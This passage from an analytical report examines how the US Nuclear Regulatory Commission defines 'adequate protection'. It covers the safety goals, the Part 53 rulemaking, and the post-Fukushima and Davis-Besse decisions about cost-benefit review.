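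To make these goals measurable, the Commission set two "quantitative health objectives":

- For an average person living within about a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people living within about ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

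At the time, about five Americans in 10,000 died in accidents each year and about two in 1,000 died of cancer. The Commission set the limits at 0.1 percent of these rates.

| Type of death | Ordinary risk per year | 0.1 percent of it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt death in an accident | 5 in 10,000 | 5 in 10 million |
| Fatal cancer | 2 in 1,000 | 2 in 1 million |

Analysts checking a plant against these objectives have to model the reactor, the weather, the spread of radioactive material and the evacuation of the neighbourhood. The NRC therefore uses two simpler measures as substitutes. The core damage frequency, which is how often the fuel would be badly damaged, should be below one in 10,000 per year of reactor operation. The large early release frequency, which counts only releases large and early enough to kill people before they can get away, should be below one in 100,000 per year.

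Dividing each health objective by the matching accident frequency gives the highest chance of death per accident that still meets the objective. If a large early release happens once in 100,000 years, a neighbour's risk of prompt death stays within five in 10 million a year as long as the release has no more than a 5 percent chance of killing that person. If core damage happens once in 10,000 years, the cancer objective is met as long as each accident gives an average person in the area no more than a 2 percent chance of fatal cancer. NRC accident studies have put both chances below these limits, so a plant that meets the stand-ins should also meet the health objectives.

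The 1986 statement also suggested a stricter guideline of one large release in a million years. The staff could not find a definition of "large" that made this consistent with the health objectives, and the Commission later dropped the guideline.

The imaginary reactor would miss one of these targets. Its severe accident, if the release came early, would happen twice in 100,000 years, which is double the target, and the pump would bring the frequency down to the target. The NRC would say that the reactor without the pump falls short of a goal, not that it fails to provide adequate protection. That shortfall may be a reason to consider the pump as an improvement, subject to the cost test.

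In 1986 the Commission believed that its existing regulations already ensured adequate protection. It wanted the safety goals as another way to judge whether those regulations, and proposals for new ones, were worthwhile. The staff therefore use the goals mainly to screen proposed improvements in the upper tier, where cost counts. The Commission also stressed that the risk estimates were uncertain, and it did not want the goals to replace defence in depth. A plant could meet both health objectives because one very reliable system kept its calculated risk low, yet have no backup if that system failed.

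This position is consistent, but it leaves the lower tier, adequate protection, without a figure. If a plant can miss the goals and still be adequately safe, adequate protection must allow more risk than the goals do, at least at some plants. The NRC has published figures for the goals, which it wants reactors to meet, but has not said how much more risk is allowed under adequate protection, which it must enforce.

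### Writing the line into Part 53

The NRC came closest to giving "adequate protection" a number when it began drafting Part 53. A 2019 law, the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, required it to write an optional licensing framework that would suit any reactor technology. The existing rules developed around reactors cooled by ordinary water, and many of them make little sense for a reactor cooled by gas or molten salt. For such designs, the NRC could not rely as heavily on compliance with familiar equipment rules, so it had to say what level of safety the equipment should achieve.

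In November 2020 the NRC staff released a first draft with two tiers of safety criteria. They drew the distinction explicitly from sections 182 and 161 of the Act and cited the 1987 court decision. A note on the draft warned that it was not an official agency position. The first tier, which corresponded to adequate protection, had three parts:

- In normal operation, no member of the public could receive more than 0.1 rem a year from the plant. (The NRC is dealing with its general radiation protection rules in a separate proposal.)
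- In any accident likely to happen more than about once in 10,000 years, a person at the edge of the area the owner controls could receive no more than 25 rem in any two hours. The same dose limit applied farther out, at the edge of a sparsely populated zone, for the whole time that the radioactive cloud took to pass.
- The plant also had to meet any additional requirements that the NRC set to ensure adequate protection.

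The second tier required further measures that were reasonable given cost, technology and operating experience. It also included the two annual risks from the safety goals, five in 10 million and two in 1 million.

The third part of the first tier was a catch-all, which the staff said they had added because of a "longstanding desire to maintain some flexibility". Under it, a plant that exceeded the dose limits would have failed to provide adequate protection, but one that met them might have failed too. The limits would have made it harder for the NRC to deny that a requirement for a dangerous plant was a matter of adequate protection, but would have done little to stop it from calling other requirements "adequate protection" to avoid the cost test.

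Cost was supposed to matter in the second tier, but the draft required every plant to keep its total risk below the two figures regardless of expense. This would have turned the Commission's goals into binding limits. The goals concern the risk of death, but the draft went further and limited the chance of receiving a dose with the "potential" to cause health effects. Since the NRC has long assumed that even a small dose slightly raises the risk of cancer, a literal reader could have taken the second figure as a limit on the chance of almost any exposure.

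The staff had invited discussion of how the tiers related to the Act and received numerous comments. In the second version, they removed the references to sections 182 and 161 from the safety objectives. In the third, from August 2021, they dropped the word "tier". The NRC's *Part 53 Subparts B and C Preliminary Rule Language Introduction* (2021) explained that adequate protection would keep "its traditional role as an NRC regulatory finding", and that the agency would presume adequate protection from compliance with Part 53 and other requirements.

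The staff barely changed the technical requirements, keeping the accident dose limit and the two annual risks. But they renamed the two groups of criteria "design basis accidents" and "licensing basis events other than design basis accidents", so a reader could no longer tell from the text which figures represented adequate protection. A footnote also described the 25 rem accident dose limit as a reference value for evaluating designs, not meant to imply an acceptable limit for an emergency dose to the public.

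Other critics objected to the draft's reliance on risk calculations. Some wanted a more traditional approach, closer to the standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, with preset design criteria supplemented by probabilistic risk assessment. The staff responded by drafting a second framework for applicants who preferred that approach. By the end of August 2022, the staff had held 24 public meetings and received 126 letters, 73 of them from licensees and industry groups.

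According to the NRC, the Commission approved only part of the draft on 4 March 2024 and rejected the second framework. The NRC's *Blueprint for Proposed CFR Part Framework* described another alternative, in which applicants would propose their own overall measure of risk and the NRC would decide whether to accept it. Guidance, rather than the rule, would explain how to choose the measure. This would give designers of unusual reactors more freedom, but the figure would be set in each application instead of in law, and the NRC would again have to judge whether it was good enough.

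In its proposed rule later that year, the NRC described the required level of safety by comparison with operating plants. It quoted a 2011 Commission statement that expected new reactors to give the public at least the same degree of protection as current ones. This comparison provides a partial standard, but the required level remains uncertain because it is unclear what current plants are required to achieve.

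The NRC finished Part 53 in March 2026, more than a year before the legal deadline, as Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reported. The final version, NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), took effect on 29 April. Its sections keep their neutral titles from 2021, as listed by the legal research site Counsel Stack, with section 53.210 for design-basis accidents and section 53.220 for other licensing-basis events.

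Under the definitions that the NRC (2026) adopted, an applicant must use "safety-related" equipment, which receives the strictest treatment, to show that the plant meets the criteria for design-basis accidents. This analysis is deterministic, meaning it tests the plant against specified accidents instead of averaging over their probabilities. For other events, the applicant may also rely on a second class of equipment that is important to safety but subject to lighter requirements.

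The NRC defines "safety criteria" as metrics that "establish a level of safety", but its list of definitions has no entry for adequate protection. It also removed some figures between the draft and final definitions. The NRC's *Preliminary Proposed Rule Language* (2021) defined an event that plants should expect as one with a frequency of at least one in 100 per year. The final definition refers to events "expected to occur one or more times" in a plant's life, and describes less likely events as "infrequent" or "rare".

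### Thresholds for what to analyse

Section 5(h) of Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to adopt, where feasible, "determinate and data-backed thresholds" so that reactor safety assessments would focus on "credible, realistic risks". In its July 2026 proposal, the NRC interpreted this as an instruction about which accidents and natural hazards reactor designers should have to consider.

The main definitions in the NRC's older reactor rules do not explain what a "design basis event" is, although the phrase determines which equipment counts as safety-related. Applicants have usually worked from a list in the NRC's guide for staff reviewers, which suits large water-cooled reactors better than other designs. The definitions in the July proposal are meant to fill that gap. DG-1454, the draft guide that contains the thresholds, also describes how thoroughly an applicant should analyse events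 above and below them.

The sorting would depend mainly on the frequency of the initiating event (the first thing to go wrong), together with some qualitative criteria. Part 53 instead classifies whole sequences of events. For example, suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling then fails once in every 1,000 attempts. The pipe break, which is the initiating event, has a frequency of one in 1,000 a year, but the whole sequence that leads to damaged fuel has a frequency of one in a million a year.

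The NRC based Part 53 on an industry method that classifies sequences by how often they are expected to occur. Sequences expected at least once in 100 years are "anticipated," those down to once in 10,000 years are "unlikely," and those down to once in two million years are "very unlikely." The damaging sequence in the example would be "very unlikely." For the July proposal, the NRC chose to sort by initiating event because sorting by sequence would typically need a full risk assessment, which its older rules do not require of every applicant.

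Neither method defines adequate protection. A frequency threshold determines how an applicant must treat an event, and other requirements determine whether the plant's response is good enough. A threshold for single events also does not limit the total risk. If a plant faced 20 separate events, each with a frequency just under one in 10,000 a year, it would experience one of the 20 about once every 500 years. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many of the events would lead to a release and how much harm the release would do.

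The NRC already sorts some natural hazards by expected frequency. Its tornado guidance uses wind speeds that a site should expect only about once in ten million years. Designers use those wind speeds to decide how strong to make a building. The frequency applies to the wind and is not the NRC's limit on accidents.

Another part of the July proposal would give a larger role to core damage frequency and large early release frequency, the stand-ins for the safety goals. Owners may already make certain changes to a plant without NRC approval if the changes cause no more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of accidents or equipment failures. The proposal would let them show this by calculating the change in both frequencies, provided they preserved defence in depth and safety margins. Here again the figures would measure the risk a change adds, without setting a limit on the total risk that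 adequate protection allows.

The event thresholds could still affect how much protection plants provide, because of the presumption of compliance. The NRC would keep its special rules on some severe events, including the loss of all alternating-current power, but it acknowledges that applicants could exclude some other events as "non-credible". The definitions would be mandatory for applications made more than 180 days after the rule took effect, and optional for existing plants.

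Once an event had dropped out, a plant with no defence against it could still comply with every rule, and the NRC would presume that the plant provided adequate protection. If the event later proved more likely than the data had suggested, the NRC could still order a backfit under the necessity exception, but it would first have to overcome that presumption.

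## Has the label been used to escape cost-benefit review?

In 2015, Republicans in Congress accused the NRC of imposing requirements on reactor owners that its own backfit rule did not justify. They suspected the agency of skipping the backfit analysis, which it may lawfully do when a requirement is necessary for adequate protection. They also objected to the analyses it carried out, in which the NRC sometimes let unmeasured benefits outweigh unfavourable figures. The NRC's records offer a little support for their suspicion about the "adequate protection" label and a good deal more for their objection to the analyses.

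### The complaint

The industry saw early how much the label would matter after Fukushima. *NRC's Post-Fukushima Recommendations* (NEI Nuclear Notes, December 2011), a blog post from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's main trade association, explained how the label would determine whether the NRC considered cost.

Republicans in Congress took up the industry's concerns. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Should Reject Lawmakers* describes two early letters from lawmakers complaining that the NRC was moving too quickly with costly requirements. One was from House energy committee chairman Fred Upton and 20 colleagues, and the other was from Senator David Vitter and six other senators. Vitter's press release, *Vitter Leads Senators, Caution NRC on Hasty Rule Implementation*, objected that the NRC had added more than 40 "safety enhancements" without careful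 review.

By 2015 James Inhofe, who had signed Vitter's letter, chaired the Senate committee that oversees the NRC. On 4 March he and other senators asked the agency to list every requirement of the past five years that had been "outside the scope of the Backfit Rule". They suggested that without structured reviews, new requirements would depend on "ad hoc, subjective decisions". They also asked how many of the remaining post-Fukushima measures would pass a rigorous cost-benefit test. In its *Responses to Requests for Information*, the NRC agreed that structured reviews were important and described the committee of senior managers it had set up to run them. It would not predict how many measures would pass, because it had not finished the analyses.

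The senators wrote again on 15 July. The NRC's *Letter from Senator James Inhofe, et al., to Chairman Burns* (2015) had the subject line "NRC's Growing Use of Qualitative Factors". Qualitative factors are benefits that the NRC describes in words because it cannot or does not quantify them. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Oversight of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016) records that Ed Whitfield, who chaired a House energy subcommittee, also objected at a September hearing to the "inappropriate use of qualitative factors" to justify rules that had no quantitative case. John Shimkus, who chaired another subcommittee, said that the industry's cost of complying with regulation had doubled in ten years.

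Inhofe gave a larger figure in October. In the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Oversight of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016), he said the industry had spent more than $4 billion since Fukushima, which comes to about $40 million for each of the 99 reactors then operating. He added that NRC staff kept sending the commissioners proposals that the staff admitted were neither significant for safety nor worth their cost.

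These sums show why owners cared, but they don't show that the NRC evaded its cost test. Some of the $4 billion may have paid for measures that would have passed the test, or that owners would have adopted anyway. Jeffrey Merrifield, a former NRC commissioner, called the requirements already in place "commonsense, cost-effective solutions" (Merrifield 2015). He objected only to adding more, arguing that regulators need to know "when to put down the pen". Testing the charge of evasion requires knowing what the NRC imposed and its stated reason for not doing an analysis. The senators' request in March produced a list of these requirements and reasons.

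### The NRC's table for 2010 to 2014

The NRC's *Final Regulations and Orders Directed to Nuclear Power Reactors* lists 34 final rules and four orders that the agency issued without a full backfit analysis. Most of the rules could never have needed one. Sorted by the main reason the NRC gave, they fall into these groups:

| Reason for having no backfit analysis | Final rules |
|---|---|
| Fees or insurance that Congress required | 8 |
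| Activities outside the reactor licence, or no provisions that impose a backfit | 7 |
| Administrative or procedural changes | 6 |
| Voluntary options, or new designs with no licence holder to protect | 6 |
| The NRC's own environmental reviews | 4 |
| Mainly the collection and reporting of information | 2 |
| Newer editions of an engineering code, with one change labelled adequate protection | 1 |

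The last entry is a 2011 rule on the codes of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which plants use to inspect and test equipment. The NRC argued that regular code updates were already part of each plant's licence and so were not backfits. It made an exception for one change, which it justified as adequate protection.

The NRC issued all four orders in response to the Fukushima accident. It based two entirely on adequate protection and one partly on it, and it exempted the fourth from the backfit rule. Across all 38 entries, adequate protection appears in four, and in two of those it covers only part of the action.

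That proportion makes the label look rarer than it was, because the NRC interpreted the senators' request broadly and listed any rule or order for power reactors that lacked an analysis, including annual fee schedules and corrections of minor errors. A fairer comparison leaves out everything that the NRC did not regard as a backfit and adds the backfits that did get an analysis, which the NRC counted as two rules and one order. The order, on vents, also appears among the 38 because only part of it had an analysis.

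This leaves seven separate actions in five years. Adequate protection was the basis for all or part of four of them:

- the 2011 engineering code rule
- the 2012 order on mitigation strategies
- the 2012 order on hardened vents
- the 2013 order that replaced it

Two other rules, one of them on emergency preparedness, went through a backfit analysis, and the remaining order had neither an analysis nor the label. The NRC can fairly say that it seldom used the label, since two of the four uses concerned the same vents, but critics can fairly reply that it used the label four of the seven times it imposed something new on existing reactors. Seven cases are too few for either point to prove much about the NRC's motives.

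### What the table cannot show

The table records the NRC's own reasons, so it would not show a backfit that the NRC had wrongly called something else. For example, a rule on planning for plant closures needed no analysis partly because it "clarified existing requirements". An owner might see such a clarification as a stricter reading of the requirements, and therefore as a backfit.

None of the 38 entries relies on the compliance exception either. The NRC may still have used it, because the table covers only final rules and orders, and disputes about compliance often begin with a staff finding about a single plant, as in the later appeal over the Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois.

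Staff can also bring about changes without issuing a rule or an order. In 2012 they asked the owners of every operating plant to reassess its earthquake and flood hazards. Such requests face a lighter test. The staff only had to show that the issue's possible importance for safety justified the burden of answering, although the answers could lead to expensive work. The NRC also publishes guidance on how to meet its requirements. In 2012 it told owners that its guidance on fuel pool instruments was not a backfit, because it described one acceptable way to comply with the order (NRC, 2012). But an owner who prefers another method has to persuade the staff to accept it.

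Owners may comply even when they think the staff are asking too much, because they depend on the NRC for licence renewals, permission to raise a reactor's output and many smaller approvals. In June 2013 the NRC warned them that its Fukushima work was slowing its review of less important applications. An owner waiting for such a decision might well install a pump rather than argue about it. The table would not record that choice, so it cannot show how often owners make it.

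The table also gives no costs, so a single order could have cost more than all 34 rules together. It covers only final decisions over five years. The NRC's *List of Regulatory Actions That Rely Upon the Qualitative Consideration of Factors* lists two rules from before then that the agency based at least partly on adequate protection. They are its 2007 rule on the attackers a plant must be able to repel and part of a 2008 rule on protecting sensitive security information. Those rules support the view that the NRC has used the label mainly after a shock, first the attacks of 2001 and then Fukushima.

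### Labelling the 2012 orders

On 17 February 2012, R. W. Borchardt, the head of the NRC's staff, asked the commissioners to approve three orders. Borchardt (2012), in *Proposed Orders and Requests for Information in Response to Lessons Learned*, described them as follows:

- **Mitigation strategies (EA-12-049).** Every plant would need plans and equipment to keep its fuel cool and its containment working after an extreme event, even if the event struck all the reactors on a site at once.
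- **Hardened vents (EA-12-050).** Boiling-water reactors with two older types of containment, Mark I and Mark II, would need reliable vents to relieve the pressure inside. At Fukushima, operators could not work the vents in time, which hampered their efforts to pump in cooling water.
- **Spent fuel pool instruments (EA-12-051).** Plants would need better gauges to show the water level in the pools where they store used fuel. Workers at Fukushima had no reliable readings and feared that a pool had boiled dry.

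The staff wanted to issue all three orders under the redefinition exception. Like the Task Force, they based their argument on defence in depth, and proposed a higher level of adequate protection that all plants would have to reach by the end of 2016. They suggested exempting the orders from the backfit rule if the commissioners did not agree.

The commissioners had already shown that they would not apply the label automatically. In December 2011, according to a list of votes from the Office of Senator Markey, all of them except the chairman, Gregory Jaczko, had declined to treat every post-Fukushima upgrade as adequate protection. Jaczko still wanted the label on all three orders, and argued in *Chairman Jaczko's Comments on SECY-12-0025* (2012) that any nuclear accident with consequences for public health or the environment was "inherently unacceptable to society". Almost any effective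 precaution makes such an accident less likely or less harmful, so adopting that test would have justified the industry's old fear that the exceptions would leave the rule with almost nothing to cover. *NRC to Issue First Post-Fukushima Safety Rules* (Claims Journal, 2012) reported that three commissioners had approved the orders by early March, but that only Jaczko wanted all the changes to be free of further cost-benefit analysis.

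Commissioner William Ostendorff agreed that the first two orders belonged to adequate protection but thought the staff had chosen the wrong exception. *Commissioner Ostendorff's Comments on SECY-12-0025* (Ostendorff, 2012) explains that the NRC had generally redefined adequate protection by making a rule that set a new minimum for everyone. When an unexpected event showed that compliance with existing requirements was not enough, the NRC had issued orders under the necessity exception. Ostendorff thought the orders on strategies and vents fell under that exception and denied that they were "raising the bar". He thought any redefinition should wait for a rulemaking with public comment and for the Commission's review of the Task Force's Recommendation 1.

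This view prevailed. Nuclear News (2012) reported that the commissioners replaced the staff's reference to "a need to redefine the level of protection" with a finding that the measures were "necessary to ensure adequate protection". Ostendorff's marked-up drafts show that little else in the argument had to change. The orders still relied on the lessons of Fukushima and on defence in depth, but with a few words changed, they now fell under the other exception.

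The necessity exception also put the Commission in an awkward position. It had found that plants needed new equipment to ensure adequate protection, yet it gave them until the end of 2016 to finish installing it, and Ostendorff wrote in the same vote that US plants were safe. A critic could conclude that the label was a convenient way to impose a desirable upgrade. The Commission's defenders could answer that the backfit rule no longer requires a danger to be immediate, and that a very unlikely event can justify a requirement without justifying a shutdown. That answer is reasonable, but it doesn't explain how the Commission knew, without a figure for adequate protection, that existing protection fell short.

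The vent requirement raises a further doubt because the Commission was acting partly on something it had known for years. Ostendorff relied on new lessons from Fukushima, but also on three decades of experience with Mark I and Mark II containments, and he noted that the NRC had never updated its regulations to reflect its 1989 letter about hardened vents.

Nobody knows whether the two orders would have passed the cost test. The NRC's list confirms that the agency prepared no regulatory analysis, its usual study of costs and benefits, for any of the three. The NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019), which later made most of these requirements a permanent rule, estimated the rule's one-time cost at only $7.2 million because plants had already done most of the work under the orders. The industry had also proposed its own programme of portable pumps and generators in December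 2011, before the orders were issued, which makes it harder to tell how much of the spending was due to the label.

### The exemption for fuel pool instruments

The third order is the best evidence against the charge that the NRC calls any requirement it wants "adequate protection." The staff had offered the commissioners a legal justification for using the label, but the commissioners rejected it.

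Ostendorff gave two reasons for withholding the label. The accident had not shown that the lack of pool instruments led to any radiological harm, and the order on mitigation strategies would already reduce the small risk from the pools. To apply the label, he wanted evidence that the lack of instruments had contributed to a release or would leave a significant risk unaddressed, not only that adding them would be a useful improvement connected with Fukushima.

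Without the label, the order should have gone through the cost test. But the staff had not shown that the instruments would substantially increase safety at a justified cost, and Ostendorff concluded that the NRC could issue the order at that point only by setting the backfit rule aside. He still thought the instruments were necessary. The pools hold a great deal of radioactive material, and he had learned from years of running naval reactors that unreliable readings confuse and distract operators in an emergency.

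The Commission agreed to what it called an administrative exemption. The NRC later told the senators that it had described the exemption in the order as a "highly exceptional action" limited to the lessons of Fukushima. According to Ostendorff, the Commission had officially made such an exemption only once before, in a 2009 rule that made designers of new reactors consider the impact of a large aircraft. Nuclear News noted that the Commission partly justified the exemption by citing the 2012 budget law, in which Congress had told it to act quickly on the most urgent recommendations.

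The exemption suggests that the commissioners believed "adequate protection" had limits, even though they could not put a number on them. If the phrase had meant whatever they wanted, they would have had no reason to invite criticism by suspending their own rule. But the episode also shows that the NRC can avoid the cost test without using the label. The test is the Commission's own regulation, and a majority waived it. Owners therefore had to install the instruments although nobody had found them necessary for adequate protection or shown that they were worth their price.

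In 2015, Ostendorff testified to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that after Fukushima the Commission had faithfully applied the backfit rule's test to requirements beyond adequate protection. That description did not fit the pool instruments, which he had voted to require.

### The 2013 vent order

In June 2013 the Commission issued a new order on vents, EA-13-109. It reaffirmed, on the basis of adequate protection, that plants needed hardened vents to prevent or limit damage to the fuel. It also required the vents to keep working during a severe accident, after the fuel had been damaged and the containment had filled with heat, radiation and possibly hydrogen. The NRC prepared a backfit analysis for this second requirement and imposed it as a cost-justified improvement.

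The order is hard to reconcile with simple evasion. The Commission had already applied the adequate-protection label to the same equipment and could have tried to extend it to the tougher specification, but it accepted the extra work of a backfit analysis instead. Its different treatment of the two specifications also hints that the commissioners thought adequate protection covered preventing fuel damage but not containing the consequences. They did not apply this distinction consistently, though, since the order on mitigation strategies also required plants to protect the containment.

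The backfit analysis, however, did not show that the dollar benefits exceeded the costs. The NRC's list gives a shortfall of $50 million to $77 million for reactors with Mark I containments and $45 million to $100 million for those with Mark II containments. To cover the shortfall, the NRC relied on benefits it did not price, including defence in depth and better control of hydrogen.

### Qualitative factors

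The backfit rule allows staff to count unmeasured benefits. It requires the costs to be justified "in view of" the increased protection, but does not require the NRC to express that protection in dollars. The senators objected that if staff can add unmeasured benefits whenever the figures fall short, a measure can pass the cost test regardless of the figures.

For example, suppose the staff say that the imaginary reactor's extra pump, which would cost $30 million and provide $3.3 million in benefits, would also strengthen defence in depth. If the Commission approves the pump for that reason, it is treating the unpriced benefit as worth at least $26.7 million, but it never has to state or defend that figure.

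The sums in real cases have been much larger. The NRC listed the regulatory actions for which qualitative factors had supported a decision that the figures alone might not have justified. The main ones that it imposed, wholly or partly, as cost-justified improvements were these:

| Requirement | Year | Amount by which costs exceeded priced benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness of plant workers for duty | 2008 | $445 million to $694 million |
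| Reactor security | 2009 | $590 million to $857 million |
| Emergency preparedness | 2011 | $60 million to $76 million |
| Vents for severe accidents, Mark I | 2013 | $50 million to $77 million |
| Vents for severe accidents, Mark II | 2013 | $45 million to $100 million |

Only the vent analysis put a dollar value on any benefits. The amounts for the other three rules include only costs, so they do not show that the rules were bad value. But the NRC approved more than $1 billion of security and fitness-for-duty requirements as "cost-justified" without estimating the benefits to the public in dollars.

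This weakens the defence the NRC could base on its table. An agency that rarely calls a requirement adequate protection may be exercising restraint, or it may seldom need the label because expensive requirements can pass the cost test without it.

The NRC's best argument for qualitative factors comes from security. To put a dollar value on the benefit of stronger defences, the staff would need to know how likely an attack is and how much the defences would reduce its chance of success. Jeff Baran, a commissioner from 2014, argued in remarks reported by RadWaste Monitor that costs are easy to quantify but nobody can predict the likelihood of a terrorist attack. Leaving out the benefit because it has no reliable figure would amount to valuing it at zero, which is probably a worse guess than a qualitative judgment.

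Baran went further and said that a narrow focus on quantified costs and benefits would probably have led to no regulatory action after Fukushima. He was criticising reliance on figures alone, but a sceptic could take his remark as an admission that the NRC imposed its main post-Fukushima requirements even though the measurable benefits did not cover the costs. Both readings are fair, and which is more persuasive depends on how much one trusts estimates for events as rare as the Fukushima tsunami.

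The NRC was already debating the issue internally when the senators wrote. In 2014 it was revising its cost-benefit guidance in response to comments from licensees, the Nuclear Energy Institute and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. On 4 March 2015, the date of Inhofe's first letter, the commissioners told the staff to quantify as much as possible and to use qualitative factors only in the limited cases where figures were not possible or practical.

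The NRC repeated this in September when it answered the July letter in a second set of *Responses to Requests for Information*. It said the Commission had not approved any wider use of qualitative factors or any new threshold for requirements, and that the backfit rule remained in effect.

The senators had also accused the staff of using inconsistent assumptions to evaluate a proposal for further protection of Mark I and Mark II containments. When the staff estimated the proposal's benefits, the senators wrote, the staff assumed that owners would not already be adding water to a damaged reactor to comply with the 2013 vent order. When estimating costs, the staff assumed that owners would be, which made the additional cost look minimal. If so, the staff counted the benefit of adding water but left out the cost. The NRC replied that the Commission had rejected the staff's plan and would take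 no action beyond the existing order. It did not deny or explain the inconsistency.

An internal check on new rules had also lapsed. The NRC has a committee of managers that reviews proposed backfits affecting all reactors, but since 2007 it had reviewed new rules only on request. It had not reviewed the containment proposal or a broader proposed rule on severe events before they reached the commissioners. In August 2015 the Commission asked the staff to consider restoring the committee's role.

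The commissioners did stop some of the proposals that had angered Congress. They rejected the containment plan, and they removed a requirement for severe-accident guidelines from the broader rule because they found it unjustified. Inhofe's complaint that staff kept sending the Commission proposals that were not worth their cost is therefore partly evidence that the cost test was working.

The 2015 instruction to use qualitative factors only where figures are impractical may have less effect on the largest cases. The NRC still cannot estimate the probability of a terrorist attack, so it could use qualitative factors for a security rule like the one in 2009. The commissioners could then approve such a rule as cost-justified again, without calling it adequate protection or estimating its benefits in dollars.

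## Has the label been withheld to spare reactor owners?

The opposite charge against the NRC is that it avoids finding that a plant lacks adequate protection when the finding would be expensive for the owner. The NRC must act on such a finding whatever the cost, so an official who wanted to spare the owner that expense would have a good reason not to make it.

The charge is hard to test because a decision to do nothing usually leaves few records. But in two cases, NRC staff drafted a requirement that the agency then dropped. In 2001 the staff prepared an order to shut down the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, then let it keep running. In 2019 the commissioners removed a requirement about floods and earthquakes from a rule the staff had written in response to Fukushima.

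An agency might drop a requirement because it weighed the cost to the owner, which the 1987 decision forbids when adequate protection is at stake. It might also drop one because it thinks the evidence of danger is too weak or believes the plants are already safe enough.

### The draft order for Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse's fuel sits in a steel vessel full of hot water under high pressure. The vessel's removable lid, or head, is about six inches thick. In 2001, the head had 69 metal tubes, called nozzles, running through it to guide the control rods, which slow or stop the nuclear reaction. The water contained boric acid, which can corrode the head if the water leaks.

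In early 2001 the operators of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of the reactor nozzles. If a crack went all the way around a nozzle, the pressure could shoot the nozzle out of the head. Cooling water would escape through the hole, and if the backup systems also failed, the fuel could melt.

On 3 August the NRC sent a bulletin to the owners of all 69 American reactors of this general type. It asked the owners of the 12 most vulnerable to inspect their nozzles by 31 December, or to explain why their plants would meet NRC requirements without an inspection by then. A proper inspection meant shutting the reactor down. *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002), a report by the agency's internal watchdog, the Inspector General, found that the deadline had no scientific basis. The staff had picked it partly to give owners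 time to book scarce crews and equipment without undue expense, so cost had affected the timetable before any owner asked for an extension.

FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, replied in September that it wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March 2002. It relied on its earlier inspections, but the staff found its photographs too poor to be useful. A critical account, *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision* (2002), adds that the most recent inspection, in 2000, had missed 24 nozzles because boric acid deposits hid them.

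The other six reactors by the same manufacturer had all turned out to have cracks. By mid-November the owners of 10 of the 12 vulnerable reactors had inspected them or agreed to do so by the deadline, and the NRC had given one more reactor a 19-day extension, leaving only Davis-Besse unresolved.

On 16 November Samuel Collins, who directed the NRC's reactor office, sent a draft shutdown order to the head of the NRC staff. In his covering memo he wrote that without the inspections, adequate protection "cannot be assured". The draft went to the commissioners on 21 November. The agency's lawyers had reviewed it and had no legal objection.

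### The compromise and the cavity

On about 27 November a senior NRC manager called FirstEnergy's president to say that the commissioners had the draft order, and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, six weeks earlier than planned. Until then it would run the reactor slightly cooler, keep emergency equipment available by postponing its maintenance, and assign an operator to perform a critical task if there was an accident.

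Between 12 and 16 NRC staff members debated the offer that day. They first voted on whether to accept it or go ahead with the order, and three wanted the order. The manager running the meeting then asked, more narrowly, whether they thought a nozzle would fail or some other significant safety event would happen before 16 February. They all agreed that a nozzle failure was unlikely and that they had no significant safety concern about running the reactor until then. Collins spoke to the three who had favoured the order, and they told him they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal dissent. He accepted the offer on 29 November.

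The second vote did not settle the question put to a vote the first time, because a plant can fall well short of the required level of safety and still be unlikely to have an accident in the next 11 weeks. The NRC later published an estimate that cracked nozzles would cause a loss of cooling water at Davis-Besse about once in 50 years of operation. At that rate, the chance of such an accident in the 47 days after the original deadline was about 1 in 400. Most people would call that unlikely, but NRC regulations require an "extremely low probability" of gross failure in this part of a plant.

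FirstEnergy shut the reactor down on 16 February 2002 and found 24 cracks in five nozzles. In early March it also found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through the steel head. Only the thin stainless steel lining underneath had held back the water. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), noted that the lining was not designed to hold the water's pressure and had begun to bulge and crack. The NRC estimated in 2004 that the head would have lasted another two to 13 months.

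### Did the owner's finances decide it?

The Inspector General concluded in December 2002 that the extension "was driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. The company had told senior NRC officials what an extra shutdown would cost and warned them about the winter electricity supply in north-western Ohio and the extra radiation dose to inspectors. Collins told the investigators that the NRC should consider an owner's "business case" if it could still maintain safety, which he called paramount. Another official said the staff had considered how much FirstEnergy would lose if it shut down and then found no cracks.

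The NRC had a formal goal of reducing "unnecessary regulatory burden", by which it meant requirements beyond those needed for reasonable assurance of safety. Under that definition, the staff should have considered FirstEnergy's costs only after finding that the plant was adequately safe.

The NRC's chairman, Meserve (2003), replied for all the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* that the finding about money was incorrect. He argued that safety came first and that the staff had allowed the extension only after agreeing unanimously that they had no significant safety concern. The bulletin had also let owners justify a later date, and the draft order was a precaution in case FirstEnergy failed to do so.

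This defence depends on what changed between 16 November, when Collins wrote that adequate protection could not be assured, and 29 November, when he accepted the extension. FirstEnergy had submitted a new risk assessment and offered its safety measures. If those measures made the plant much safer, the staff had a good reason to change their minds.

Several NRC officials doubted the value of the measures FirstEnergy had offered, and one called them "window dressing". One measure was to cut the operating temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit, which was supposed to slow the cracks. According to an internal email quoted in *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, two months at the lower temperature would reduce a crack's growth by less than two degrees of the nozzle's 360-degree circumference.

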